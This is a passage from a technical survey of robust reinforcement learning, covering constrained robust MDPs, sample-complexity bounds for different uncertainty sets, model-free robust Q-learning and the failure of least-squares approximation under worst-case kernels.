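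In the paper's example, a process earns 1 per step at home and must also spend some time away. One action stays home. The other leaves with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the process returns after one step. The discount factor is 0.5. The printed gap of 21/22 assumes a required discounted time away of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. A gap still exists when the requirement is 1/9. The best stationary policy then chooses to leave with probability 0.47 and guarantees a return of 1.700, while the best Lagrange multiplier gives 1.727.

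The planner can close this gap by tossing a coin once at the start and then either always staying or always trying to leave. This guarantees exactly 1.727 at home and 1/9 away. In an ordinary MDP, some stationary policy would do as well as the coin toss, but here which stationary policy does so depends on the unknown kernel.

Several algorithms from 2025 try to solve the constrained problem with stationary policies. Kitamura's method searches for the lowest achievable cost by bisection and runs subgradient descent at each trial value, so it depended on the false dominance claim. The method of Ma and colleagues improves the objective when all the constraints hold and otherwise tries to reduce the violation of one of them. It needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations, but leaves an error proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set. They added this error term after a peer-review discussion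 exposed a mistake in the first version.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) minimize the larger of the scaled objective and the worst constraint violation in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. They claim that their method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to find a feasible policy within ε of the optimum, if some optimal policy meets the constraints with a known margin. At a discount factor of 0.9, the method ran about two to four times as fast as Kitamura's.

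This claim appears to conflict with another result of Kitamura and colleagues, including Ghosh. They proved that even deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has a feasible policy is NP-hard for a finite sa-rectangular set of kernels. The proof again uses 3-SAT, with one cost function per clause. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has a worst cost of b. If it is not, every policy has some cost of at least b + γ²/(2(2 − γ)) in the worst case. Setting the limit halfway between these values gives every satisfiable case a known margin, so the problem remains NP-hard even with such a margin. The result does not contradict the bound of Ma and colleagues, because the kernels in the proof differ as much as possible, which makes the error term in that bound large.

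Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the Lagrange multipliers and let the adversary choose the one kernel that is worst for the weighted sum of the objective and the constraints. For convex rectangular sets, they prove an error on the order of 1/T after T iterations with exact gradients, and T^(−1/3) with T samples. They assume that for every kernel some policy meets the constraints with some slack. A safety guarantee needs a stronger condition, that a single policy does so for all kernels. The kernel that is worst for the weighted sum may also not be the worst for a particular constraint, so a planner should still evaluate the final policy against each constraint separately, which robust value iteration does efficiently for rectangular sets.

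## How much data a robust policy needs

The planning methods described so far assume that the planner knows the nominal kernel. A learner usually has only samples from it, for example from a simulator that resembles the real system but doesn't exactly match it. This problem is usually called distributionally robust reinforcement learning. The uncertainty set is a ball around the kernel that generates the data, and its radius describes how far the real system may differ from the simulator. More data gives a more precise estimate of the ball's center but does not reduce its radius.

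In the standard setup, the learner has a generative model, a simulator that can sample a next state for any state-action pair. It draws N samples for each pair, or NSA in total, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The goal is to find a policy whose robust value is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible in every state. The sample complexity is the total number of samples needed to find such a policy.

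Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, as we do throughout this section, learning an ordinary MDP takes about H³SA/ε² samples, and no method can do better.

### The plug-in method

The simplest method estimates the kernel from transition counts, puts a ball of the given radius around the estimate, and runs robust value iteration. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved early bounds for this method that grow with S²A. The bound of Yang and colleagues also grows without limit as the radius approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary MDP. Shi, Li and colleagues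 (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, removed both the S² dependence and the unlimited growth at small radii for total variation and chi-square balls.

Write V(π) for the robust value of a policy around the true nominal kernel and V̂(π) for its robust value around the estimated one. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one the learner computes, then

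V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is the best policy for the estimated kernel, so the loss is at most the underestimate of π* plus the overestimate of π̂. The overestimate is harder to bound because π̂ depends on the same samples, which is the optimizer's curse again. Shi and colleagues handle this dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the computed values with those of a nearly identical problem that ignores some of the samples.

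Both errors build up from the errors in single updates. The dual formula for a total variation ball uses only averages under the nominal distribution, so the learner needs accurate estimates of those averages, not of all S entries in every row. An average of N samples is off by about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the next value. Since s cannot exceed H, the errors add up to at most H²/√N over H steps. Bringing this below ε takes H⁴/ε² samples per pair.

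But the standard deviation cannot be that large at every step, because the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total return. Shi and colleagues use this to bound the total error by about H√(D/N), where D is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires about H²D/ε² samples per pair. In an ordinary MDP, D can be as large as H, which gives H³/ε².

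### Total variation sets

With a total variation ball of radius ρ, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, wherever it is. This keeps the values of different states close together. A single step adds a reward of at most 1, and only the remaining probability 1 − ρ can carry an existing difference forward, so

D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)D, and therefore D ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ))

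This limit is never above H, and for a large radius it is close to 1/ρ. The sample complexity is therefore

H² × min(H, 1/ρ) × SA/ε²

so robust learning with these sets is never harder than ordinary learning. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.5, D falls from 100 to about 2, and the multiple of SA/ε² falls fiftyfold, from 1,000,000 to 20,000. But a radius of 0.5 is extreme, since it lets the adversary redirect half of every transition. At a radius of 0.05 the saving is fivefold, and at 0.01 or below there is none.

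Shi and colleagues also proved that no method can do better. Their proof uses two problems in which an agent tries to get from a state with reward 0 to one with reward 1. One of two actions succeeds with probability p and the other with probability p − Δ, and the problems differ only in which action is which. Let m be the larger of 1 − γ and ρ, and let p be slightly above m, since the adversary could block the transition if p were below ρ. Choosing the wrong action lowers the value by about HΔ/m, so a loss of ε corresponds to Δ = mε/H. Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of p/Δ² samples, which is H²/(mε²), the same as the upper bound.

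The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way, but the constant is about 2.3 million in the upper bound and about 0.00001 in the lower bound. A user can learn from these results what makes a problem harder, but not how many samples to collect.

### Why the shape of the set matters

Suppose a machine breaks down with a small nominal probability p at each step, and the adversary wants to raise that probability. A total variation ball lets it reach p + ρ. A chi-square ball lets it reach p + √(ρp(1 − p)), and for a Kullback-Leibler ball we can find the answer numerically. The table gives the worst-case probability for a true p of 0.0001, for a slightly wrong estimate, and for a sample that happens to contain no breakdowns:

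| Estimated probability | Total variation, radius 0.01 | Chi-square, radius 1 | Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00010 | 0.01010 | 0.01010 | 0.0129 |
| 0.00012 | 0.01012 | 0.01107 | 0.0134 |
| 0 | 0.01000 | 0 | 0 |

The total variation ball leaves the estimation error of 0.00002 unchanged, while the chi-square ball multiplies it by almost 50 and the Kullback-Leibler ball by about 25.

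For a chi-square ball, the multiplier is about √ρ/(2√p). Multiplying this by the standard error of the estimate, about √(p/N), gives an error in the worst-case probability of about √ρ/(2√N), however rare the breakdown is. In an ordinary MDP, the error is only about √(p/N), which shrinks as the event becomes rarer. If each breakdown reduces the return by up to H and the error recurs over H steps, the total error is on the order of H²√(ρ/N), so keeping it below ε requires on the order of ρH⁴/ε² samples per state-action pair.

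Shi and colleagues proved an upper bound of (1 + ρ)H⁴SA/ε² and a lower bound that matches it when the radius ρ is about 1. At that radius and a discount factor of 0.99, learning takes on the order of 100 times as many samples as in an ordinary MDP. For larger sets, the bounds no longer match. At a radius of 10, in units of SA/ε², the lower bound is about 68,000 and the upper bound is 1.1 billion, compared with 1 million for an ordinary MDP. The bounds therefore don't show whether robustness makes learning harder at that radius.

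Kullback-Leibler sets also have a problem with outcomes missing from the sample. A learner with N samples will probably not see an outcome whose probability is well below 1/N. A chi-square ball could raise that probability to at most about √(ρ/N), which is no worse than ordinary sampling error. A Kullback-Leibler ball can raise it much further. For example, a ball of radius 0.05 can raise a probability of one in a million to 0.0064. If the sample misses the outcome, the estimated ball excludes it, and the resulting error barely shrinks until the learner has about a million samples for that state-action pair. The bounds for these sets therefore contain a factor of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability.

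Some upper bounds also grow exponentially with the horizon H. The dual formula for a Kullback-Leibler ball takes the logarithm of an average of exp(−z/λ). That average can be as small as exp(−H/λ), so the logarithm can magnify an error in it by a factor of up to exp(H/λ). The known lower bounds contain no such factor, so it may come from the proofs rather than the problem.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Yudan Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tightened the bounds for sa-rectangular Kullback-Leibler sets. The best earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of H/p_min or H², whichever is larger. The paper also extended the lower bound, which had covered only some radii, to every radius. For radii below 1, the new upper bound is smaller than the old one by a factor of at least 1/p_min or H, whichever is smaller. With p_min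 at 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, that factor is at least 100.

### Other sets and the average reward

*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier and colleagues, 2023) covers both sa-rectangular and s-rectangular L_p balls. The plug-in method needs H⁴SA/ε² samples in general, but only H³SA/ε², the same as for an ordinary MDP, if the radius is small enough.

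With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may be randomized. Yang and colleagues covered the infinitely many randomized policies with a fine grid in their proof, and got a bound that grows with S²A² for Kullback-Leibler sets. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) instead measures how sensitive the robust update is to errors in the kernel. This lowers the bound to H⁴SA/(p_min ε²) for every radius. With 100 states and 10 actions, that removes a factor of 1,000. The result also covers a family of divergences that includes chi-square, and rewards that depend on the next state, as in the shop example. The abstract leaves out the factor 1/p_min, which can be larger than all the others.

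Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound of this kind for the long-run average reward. It depends on the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps until the starting state has little influence on the current state. They first showed that a discounted problem takes about t_mix² × H²SA/ε² samples. An error of ε in the average reward corresponds to an error of about Hε in the discounted return, so replacing ε with Hε cancels the factors of H and leaves t_mix² × SA/ε².

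This result requires that every policy mixes under the nominal kernel and that the radius is small enough that the adversary cannot stop the process from mixing. If the radius is larger, the set may contain models in which the long-run average reward depends on the starting state, and the usual average-reward Bellman equation then fails.

These are the bounds as multiples of SA/ε²:

| Set | Rectangularity | Upper bound | Lower bound | Source |
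| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary MDP) | | H³ | H³ | |
| Total variation | sa | H² × min(H, 1/ρ) | The same | Shi and colleagues |
| Chi-square | sa | (1 + ρ)H⁴ | H³ if ρ is below 1/(4H), otherwise ρ × max(1, H⁴/(1 + ρ)⁴) | Shi and colleagues |
| L_p norm | sa or s | H⁴, or H³ for a small radius | H³ for a small radius | Clavier and colleagues |
| Kullback-Leibler and related | s | H⁴/p_min | H² × min(H, 1/ρ), for chi-square only | Li, Wang and Si; Yang and colleagues |
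| Kullback-Leibler and related, average reward | sa | t_mix², for a small radius | t_mix, from the ordinary problem | Chen and colleagues |

### Learning from existing records

With a generative model, the learner can sample any state-action pair at will, but an offline learner has only records that someone else collected. The simplest assumption is that every pair makes up at least a fraction μ of these records. Shi and colleagues show that 1/μ then replaces SA in their upper bounds. If the records cover all pairs equally, 1/μ equals SA and the bounds stay the same. If the rarest of 1,000 pairs makes up one record in 100,000, the bounds are 100 times higher.

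The learner does not need data on every state-action pair, since good policies may never use many of them. An ordinary offline learner can manage with records of the states that a good policy visits under the nominal kernel. A robust learner also needs records of the states that the policy would visit under the worst kernel.

For example, suppose an operator has always run a machine gently and it has never broken down. The records are enough to predict the nominal return from gentle running. But if the uncertainty set allows a 0.05 probability of breaking down, the robust value also depends on how long repairs take, and the records contain no repairs. Published bounds account for this with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the policy, under the worst-case model, often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data. For total variation sets, one such bound is C × H⁴S²A/ε², where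 C is the coefficient and H is now the number of steps in an episode.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use robustness to protect against sampling error rather than differences between a simulator and reality. They estimate a policy's average reward from a single long record generated by another, unknown policy. They build the uncertainty set from large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading sample falls as the record grows. The worst case over this set is the least pessimistic estimate for which the probability of overestimating the reward falls at a chosen exponential rate. Because the set is coupled, computing that worst case is hard in general, so they use the Langevin search described in the section on coupled sets.

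### States that training never reaches

An online learner collects its own data by running policies in the training environment in episodes of H steps. Its regret is the total amount by which its policies' robust values fall short of the best robust value over K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that learning a robust policy by interacting with the training environment can be impossible. In their example, the process starts in a good state with reward 1 and always stays there during training. In a bad state with reward 0, one action returns the process to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The learner never sees the bad state, so it cannot find out which action is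 better there, but a total variation ball lets the adversary send the process to that state with probability ρ.

With three-step episodes, ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the wrong action lowers the robust value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. Any learner loses at least 0.04 per episode on average in one of the two versions of the problem, no matter how many episodes it runs. For longer episodes, the regret is at least on the order of ρHK. With a generative model, a few dozen samples from the bad state would almost certainly be enough to identify the right action. A user whose simulator can start from any state should therefore use that ability.

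The same problem arises if the training environment reaches the bad state with probability 2^(−H), because the learner then needs a number of episodes exponential in H to see it. Dong and coauthors had claimed that their algorithm achieves regret proportional to √K for total variation sets, but Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof.

### Conditions under which online learning works

Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds if the process can fail permanently and earns nothing afterwards. The learner then needs no data from the worst state, because that state's value is known to be zero. The adversary does best by sending the process there with probability ρ, and otherwise it can affect only transitions that occur in training.

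In the running example, with values (10, 6, 0) and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case mean is 5.8. This is 0.9 times 6.44, where 6.44 is the average of the worst 90% of outcomes under the nominal distribution. A learner can estimate that average from training data alone.

To encourage exploration, their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated values of state-action pairs it has rarely tried. It needs about H² × min(H, 1/ρ) × SA/ε² episodes, which is no more than exploration requires in an ordinary MDP. We cannot satisfy the assumption by adding an artificial failure state that the process never reaches, as we could in an ordinary MDP, because a total variation ball would let the adversary send the process there.

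He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace this assumption with a limit on how much more often the process visits a state under the worst kernel than in training. Let C be the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and states. It is infinite in the example with the unseen bad state. Their algorithm also explores with bonuses, and it needs the following numbers of episodes, as multiples of SA/ε²:

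| Set | Episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Total variation | C × S²H⁴ |
| Chi-square | C × (1 + √ρ)² × S²H⁴ |
| Kullback-Leibler | C × (1 + H√S/(ρ p_min))² × H² |

They also proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to √(CK) in some problems, so the dependence on C is unavoidable. In a small test problem, the learned policy got worse as they raised C with the number of episodes fixed. C depends on the unknown kernel, so a learner cannot check in advance whether C is small.

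Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim to need no such assumption for chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets. They argue that these divergences handle uncertainty more smoothly than total variation does, and that rarely visited states therefore cause no trouble. Their bound for chi-square sets is H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² samples. This conflicts with the lower bound of He and colleagues, which also covers chi-square sets, and a simple chain of states is a counterexample to the claim.

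At each link of the chain, the process moves to the next link with probability 1/4 and otherwise escapes to a safe state with reward 1 at every step. A chi-square ball of radius 3 lets the adversary raise that probability to 1, so in the worst case the process always reaches the end. There the learner chooses between two actions, which lead to a final reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. In the worst case these probabilities fall to 0.38 and 0, so the choice determines the whole robust value. With 40 links, the process reaches the end in about one training episode in 10^24, yet the claimed bound for ε = 0.1 is only about 5 × 10^12 samples.

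Their bound for Kullback-Leibler sets is not open to the same objection. But it contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10^87 for episodes of just ten steps, so it gives no useful guarantee.

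## Learning without a model and with function approximation

The plug-in methods in the previous section estimate the whole kernel, which can take S²A numbers. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is a billion. Model-free methods store only a value for each state-action pair, or 100,000 numbers in this case. The best-known one is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s and observing a reward r and next state s′, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) a small step toward the target

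r + γV(s′), where V(s′) = max over actions b of Q(s′, b)

In ordinary model-free learning, a target computed from one sampled next state may be far off, but its average equals the Bellman update, so the errors cancel over many small steps. The robust update takes the minimum expected value over a set of distributions, and the average of a target computed from one sampled next state usually differs from it.

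### Why one sample is not enough

In the running example, with values (10, 6, 0) and probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the worst mean over a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 is 5.55. A learner with one sample per target would center the ball on a distribution that puts all the probability on the sampled state. That ball contains no other distribution, so the worst case is the sampled value, and the targets average 6.8. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that robust Q-learning then reduces to ordinary Q-learning. With two samples per target, the average falls to 6.19, which is still higher than the correct 5.55.

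The bias is zero or optimistic, so a robust learner that uses small batches tends to overestimate worst-case values. For all the divergences discussed here, the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution. By Jensen's inequality, its average over random estimates of that distribution is at least its value at the true distribution.

### Contamination sets

For a contamination set of radius ρ, the worst case mixes the nominal mean with the lowest value of any state. It is linear in the nominal distribution, so one sample is enough. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used this to build a robust Q-learning algorithm. At each step, the learner

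1. takes an action a in state s and observes r and s′
2. finds the lowest value, min V, in its current table
3. sets Q(s, a) to (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′) + γρ × min V ]

where η is the step size. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the sampled next state contributes 9, 5.4 or 0, which averages to the correct 6.12. A total variation ball around a single sample gives the same three numbers, so a learner who used one for a total variation set would also get 6.12, when the right answer is 5.8.

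The table converges to the optimal robust values if the learner keeps trying every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. To come within ε, it needs about

H⁵/(με²) + t_mix × H/μ

steps along a single trajectory, where H = 1/(1 − γ), μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair and t_mix is the mixing time. Ordinary Q-learning had the same bound at the time.

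Wang and Zou trained both learners on FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes in it), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a taxi problem. During training, each transition had some probability of leading to a random state. They removed this disturbance for testing. The robust learner earned more reward, and its lead grew as that probability increased. But this kind of set only lowers the discount factor, as an earlier section showed. Ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ) should therefore find the same policy, but Wang and Zou compared their method only with adversarial training and with ordinary Q-learning at the original discount factor, γ. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on their algorithm.

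### Unbiased targets from random batches

For Kullback-Leibler sets, Liu and coauthors proposed in 2022 to remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which randomizes the batch size. Let W(n) be the average worst case computed from 2^n samples. In the running example, W(0) is 6.8, W(1) is 6.19, and W(n) approaches 5.55 as n grows. The learner draws n with probability p(n) = g(1 − g)^n and then takes 2^(n+1) samples. It computes the worst case from the full batch, subtracts the average of the worst cases from the two halves, and divides the difference by p(n). Averaged over n, these corrections add up to

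[W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … = 5.55 − 6.8

Adding the value of one sampled next state, which averages 6.8, gives a target with exactly the right mean.

The expected batch size is 2g/(2g − 1), which is finite only if the parameter g is above 1/2. Liu and coauthors chose a smaller g, so each round of their algorithm needs infinitely many samples on average. The proof of finite variance needs g below 3/4, because otherwise the rare corrections become too large when divided by their tiny probabilities. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use g = 5/8. Each round then takes an average of ten samples per state-action pair, five for the next state and five for the reward, which is also uncertain in their model.

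The first finite bound proved for this kind of learning is H⁵SA/(p_min⁶ρ⁴ε²), where p_min now covers the reward probabilities too. The proof also requires the radius ρ to be at most about p_min/2. If p_min is 0.01, the factors p_min and ρ alone multiply the bound by at least 10²¹. The method does far better in practice. It converged on an inventory problem with a radius of 0.5, although the theorem allows only about 0.06 there. On another problem, the errors suggested that the true dependence on the horizon is H⁴.

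A simpler method uses batches of a fixed size, large enough to keep the bias small. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, proved that this takes H⁵SA/(p_min³ε²) samples. They then lowered H⁵ to H⁴ with variance reduction. The learner occasionally uses a large batch to estimate the robust update for its current Q-table. In between, it uses small batches only to estimate how much the update has changed since the last large batch. It computes the old and new updates from the same samples, so most of the noise in their difference cancels. Neither bound grows as the radius shrinks to zero, though both assume a small radius.

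*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses multilevel Monte Carlo for the long-run average reward, but caps the batch size. The cap brings back a small bias, which can be set to suit the required accuracy.

### Learning from a single trajectory

All these batches require a generative model. A robot that learns while it moves sees one next state at a time and cannot go back for another. Liang and colleagues get around this by remembering a few running averages for each state-action pair. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, the worst-case next value can be written as

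max over α of [ α − √(1 + ρ) × √M₂ ], where M₂ is the nominal mean of max(α − V(s′), 0)²

The bias comes from putting a noisy sample under the square root. The algorithm instead tracks M₂ and the mean M₁ of max(α − V(s′), 0), and makes three updates after each transition:

1. It moves its estimates of M₁ and M₂ toward the new sample, with the largest step size.
2. It changes α by a smaller step size times 1 − √(1 + ρ) × M₁/√M₂, the slope of the formula above.
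3. It moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ(α − √(1 + ρ) × √M₂), with the smallest step size.

Because the step sizes shrink at different rates, the averages have time to settle before α moves much, and α has time to settle before Q moves much. Liang and colleagues proved that the table converges to the optimal robust values for a family of divergences that includes Kullback-Leibler, but they gave no convergence rate. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) would give a rate of about 1/t after t steps for chi-square sets if a curvature condition holds, which may require further assumptions on the uncertainty set.

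| Method | Set | Data | Samples to come within ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Q-learning | Contamination | One trajectory | H⁵/(με²) + t_mix × H/μ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Kullback-Leibler | Generative model | H⁵SA/(p_min⁶ρ⁴ε²) |
| Fixed batches | Kullback-Leibler | Generative model | H⁵SA/(p_min³ε²) |
| Fixed batches with variance reduction | Kullback-Leibler | Generative model | H⁴SA/(p_min³ε²) |
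| Three step sizes | Chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and related | One trajectory | No bound |

Liang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid where a robot walks along the water's edge to a goal worth 5, and loses 1 if it lands in the water. Wind moves it in a random direction with probability 0.5 in training and up to 0.9 in the tests. The robust policies first walk away from the water and then toward the goal. A radius of 1 worked best for wind probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 at 0.9. The algorithm learned about as fast as a model-based method and much faster than Liu and coauthors' algorithm.

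The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning in the training environment. Ordinary Q-learning therefore did not find the policy with the highest return there, so some of the advantage probably has nothing to do with robustness. A contamination learner did about as well as ordinary Q-learning, and sometimes worse. Liang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but a learner that only discounts the future more heavily has no particular reason to avoid the water.

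### When approximation breaks the contraction

Large problems have too many states to store a value for each one in a table. The simplest alternative is linear function approximation, which describes each state by a few features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. After each Bellman update, the learner uses least squares to project the result onto the set of weighted sums of the features.

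In an ordinary MDP, evaluating a policy with a least-squares projection works if the projection weights each state by how often the policy visits it, because the update followed by the projection is then a contraction. In a robust MDP, the data come from the nominal kernel but the update uses the worst kernel, under which the policy visits states at different frequencies.

The machine example shows what can go wrong. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every value is zero, and the approximation gives a working machine the value w and a broken one 2w. Setting w = 0 would be exactly right. A machine that runs hard is working ten times as often as it is broken under the nominal kernel, so the fit uses weights of 10 and 1. If w is negative, the adversary raises the break probability to 0.4. The update then gives 0.9 × 1.4w for a working machine and 0.9w for a broken one, and the least-squares fit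 to these two numbers is

new w = 0.9 × (10 × 1.4 + 2) / (10 + 4) × w = 1.029w

An initial guess of −1 therefore becomes about −17 after 100 rounds and keeps growing in magnitude. With the nominal break probability of 0.1, each round would multiply w by 0.84 and the error would shrink toward zero.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that rules this out. For some β below 1, every kernel P in the set must satisfy

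γP(s′ | s, a) ≤ β × P̂(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the kernel that generates the data and a is the action of the policy under evaluation. If two value functions differ by u(s′) in state s′, their robust updates differ by at most γ times the average of |u| under some kernel in the set, and so by at most β times its average under P̂. Averaging under P̂ cannot increase the weighted norm, and neither can the projection, so each round shrinks the error by at least a factor of β. The iteration then has a unique fixed point, whose error is at most on the order of 1/(1 − β) times the best that the features allow.

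The condition is strict because no transition may become more likely by a factor of 1/γ or more. This limits the machine's break probability to 0.111 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.101 at 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the iteration above diverges only if the adversary can raise the break probability beyond 0.356. Tamar and colleagues also showed that violating the condition in a single state can cause divergence, even if the learner stores that state's value exactly.

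The condition does not apply to transitions that end the process. This helps with problems where the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a stock option. In simulated option trading, the robust policy earned more in the worst outcomes and less in the best ones. Averaging methods, such as grouping similar states and giving each group one value, need no condition because they never increase the largest error.

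*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) and *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020) require similar limits on the discount factor, although the second paper's method still converged in tests where the discount factor exceeded its limit. Wang and Zou avoid the limit for contamination sets by running gradient descent on the projected Bellman error. That error isn't convex in the weights, so they prove only that the method approaches a stationary point, which may give a poor estimate of the robust value.

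### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, learn from a fixed set of records and allow any class of functions, including neural networks. They use total variation sets and assume a permanent failure state worth zero, much as Lu and colleagues do for online learning. The dual formula for the worst case then simplifies to

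max over α of [ nominal mean of min(V(s′), α) − ρα ]

The best α differs between state-action pairs, and finding it separately for each one is impossible in a large problem. Panaganti and colleagues therefore learn a function g(s, a) that predicts it. Each round of robust fitted Q-iteration consists of two regressions:

1. Choose g to maximize the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρ × g(s, a) over all the records.
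2. Fit the new Q by least squares to the targets r + γ[ min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρ × g(s, a) ].

The first step estimates g, the level that the next state's value exceeds with probability ρ. Once g is fixed, the target is an ordinary average over next states, so one sampled next state per record is enough. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, g is 10 and the three possible next states contribute 9, 5 and −1, which average to the correct 5.8 when weighted by their probabilities.

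If the rest of the calculation were exact, a poor g would still give a lower bound on the robust value, because the formula takes a maximum over α and any other α gives a lower number. But errors in the second regression can raise or lower the estimate, and taking the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates. The learned Q is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the return.

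Panaganti and colleagues instead bound how far the final policy falls short of the best robust value. After K rounds with N records, the loss is, with high probability, at most

γ^K × H² + √C × (√(6ε₁) + γε₂) × H² + (16H³/ρ) × √(18C × L/N)

C measures how unevenly the records cover the state-action pairs that policies visit, and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, plus a term for the confidence level. The mean squared error ε₁ measures how far a robust update can take a function outside the class for Q, and ε₂ is the corresponding error for g. The records need to cover only the pairs that policies visit under the nominal kernel, because the adversary lowers the return most by moving probability to the failure state, which makes every other state less likely.

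More data shrinks only the last term. At a discount factor of 0.99, H² is 10,000, so keeping the contribution of ε₁ below 1 requires a root-mean-square error below 0.00004 on values of up to 100, which nobody can verify for a neural network. Getting the last term below 1 is also impractical, because it takes about 10¹⁹ records even with C = 1, L = 20 and a radius of 0.1.

*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) penalizes the adversary by λ per unit of total variation instead of limiting the radius. If there is a failure state with value zero, the adversary gains by moving probability there only from states with value above λ. The target is then r + γ × min(V(s′), λ), so the best g is the constant λ.

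### Linear mixtures and general function classes

The bound above depends heavily on ε₁, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) notes that common function classes are not closed under robust updates. With the factor sets described earlier, however, ε₁ is zero if the reward is linear in their known weights u_sa(i), because every updated Q is then linear in those weights too.

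*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead treats the factors as known kernels and the weights used to mix them as uncertain. For example, a car's motion might be a mixture of a dry-road model with weight 0.9 and an icy-road model with weight 0.1. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.05 around these weights lets the adversary raise the weight of ice to 0.207. The usual exponential formula gives the worst case, but over two factors instead of thousands of states. The set contains only mixtures of the known factors, so it excludes absurd transitions but doesn't protect against a road condition that nobody modeled.

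The 2025 paper on general function approximation presents an online method that needs neither linear structure nor existing data covering the important states. Theories of this kind measure a problem's difficulty by its Bellman-Eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one can reveal an error in the value estimates that the earlier ones did not. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) defines a robust version for several interacting learners. It also needs a second quantity that relates training errors to errors in predicted values under the worst kernel. Such a link is necessary for any function class, because every online learner fails in the earlier example where training never reaches the bad state. A valid bound must either exclude that example by assumption or become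 useless there.

### Tests with neural networks

Panaganti and colleagues tested their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, on CartPole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained on records from the standard simulator, then changed the force of the pushes on the cart, replaced some actions with random ones, or changed the stiffness of the robot's leg joints. Over 20 training runs, the algorithm maintained its performance better than its non-robust version and the standard deep learning methods DQN and TD3. A "soft-robust" method, which trains on several models from the uncertainty set and optimizes the average, did about as well on CartPole but worse on Hopper.

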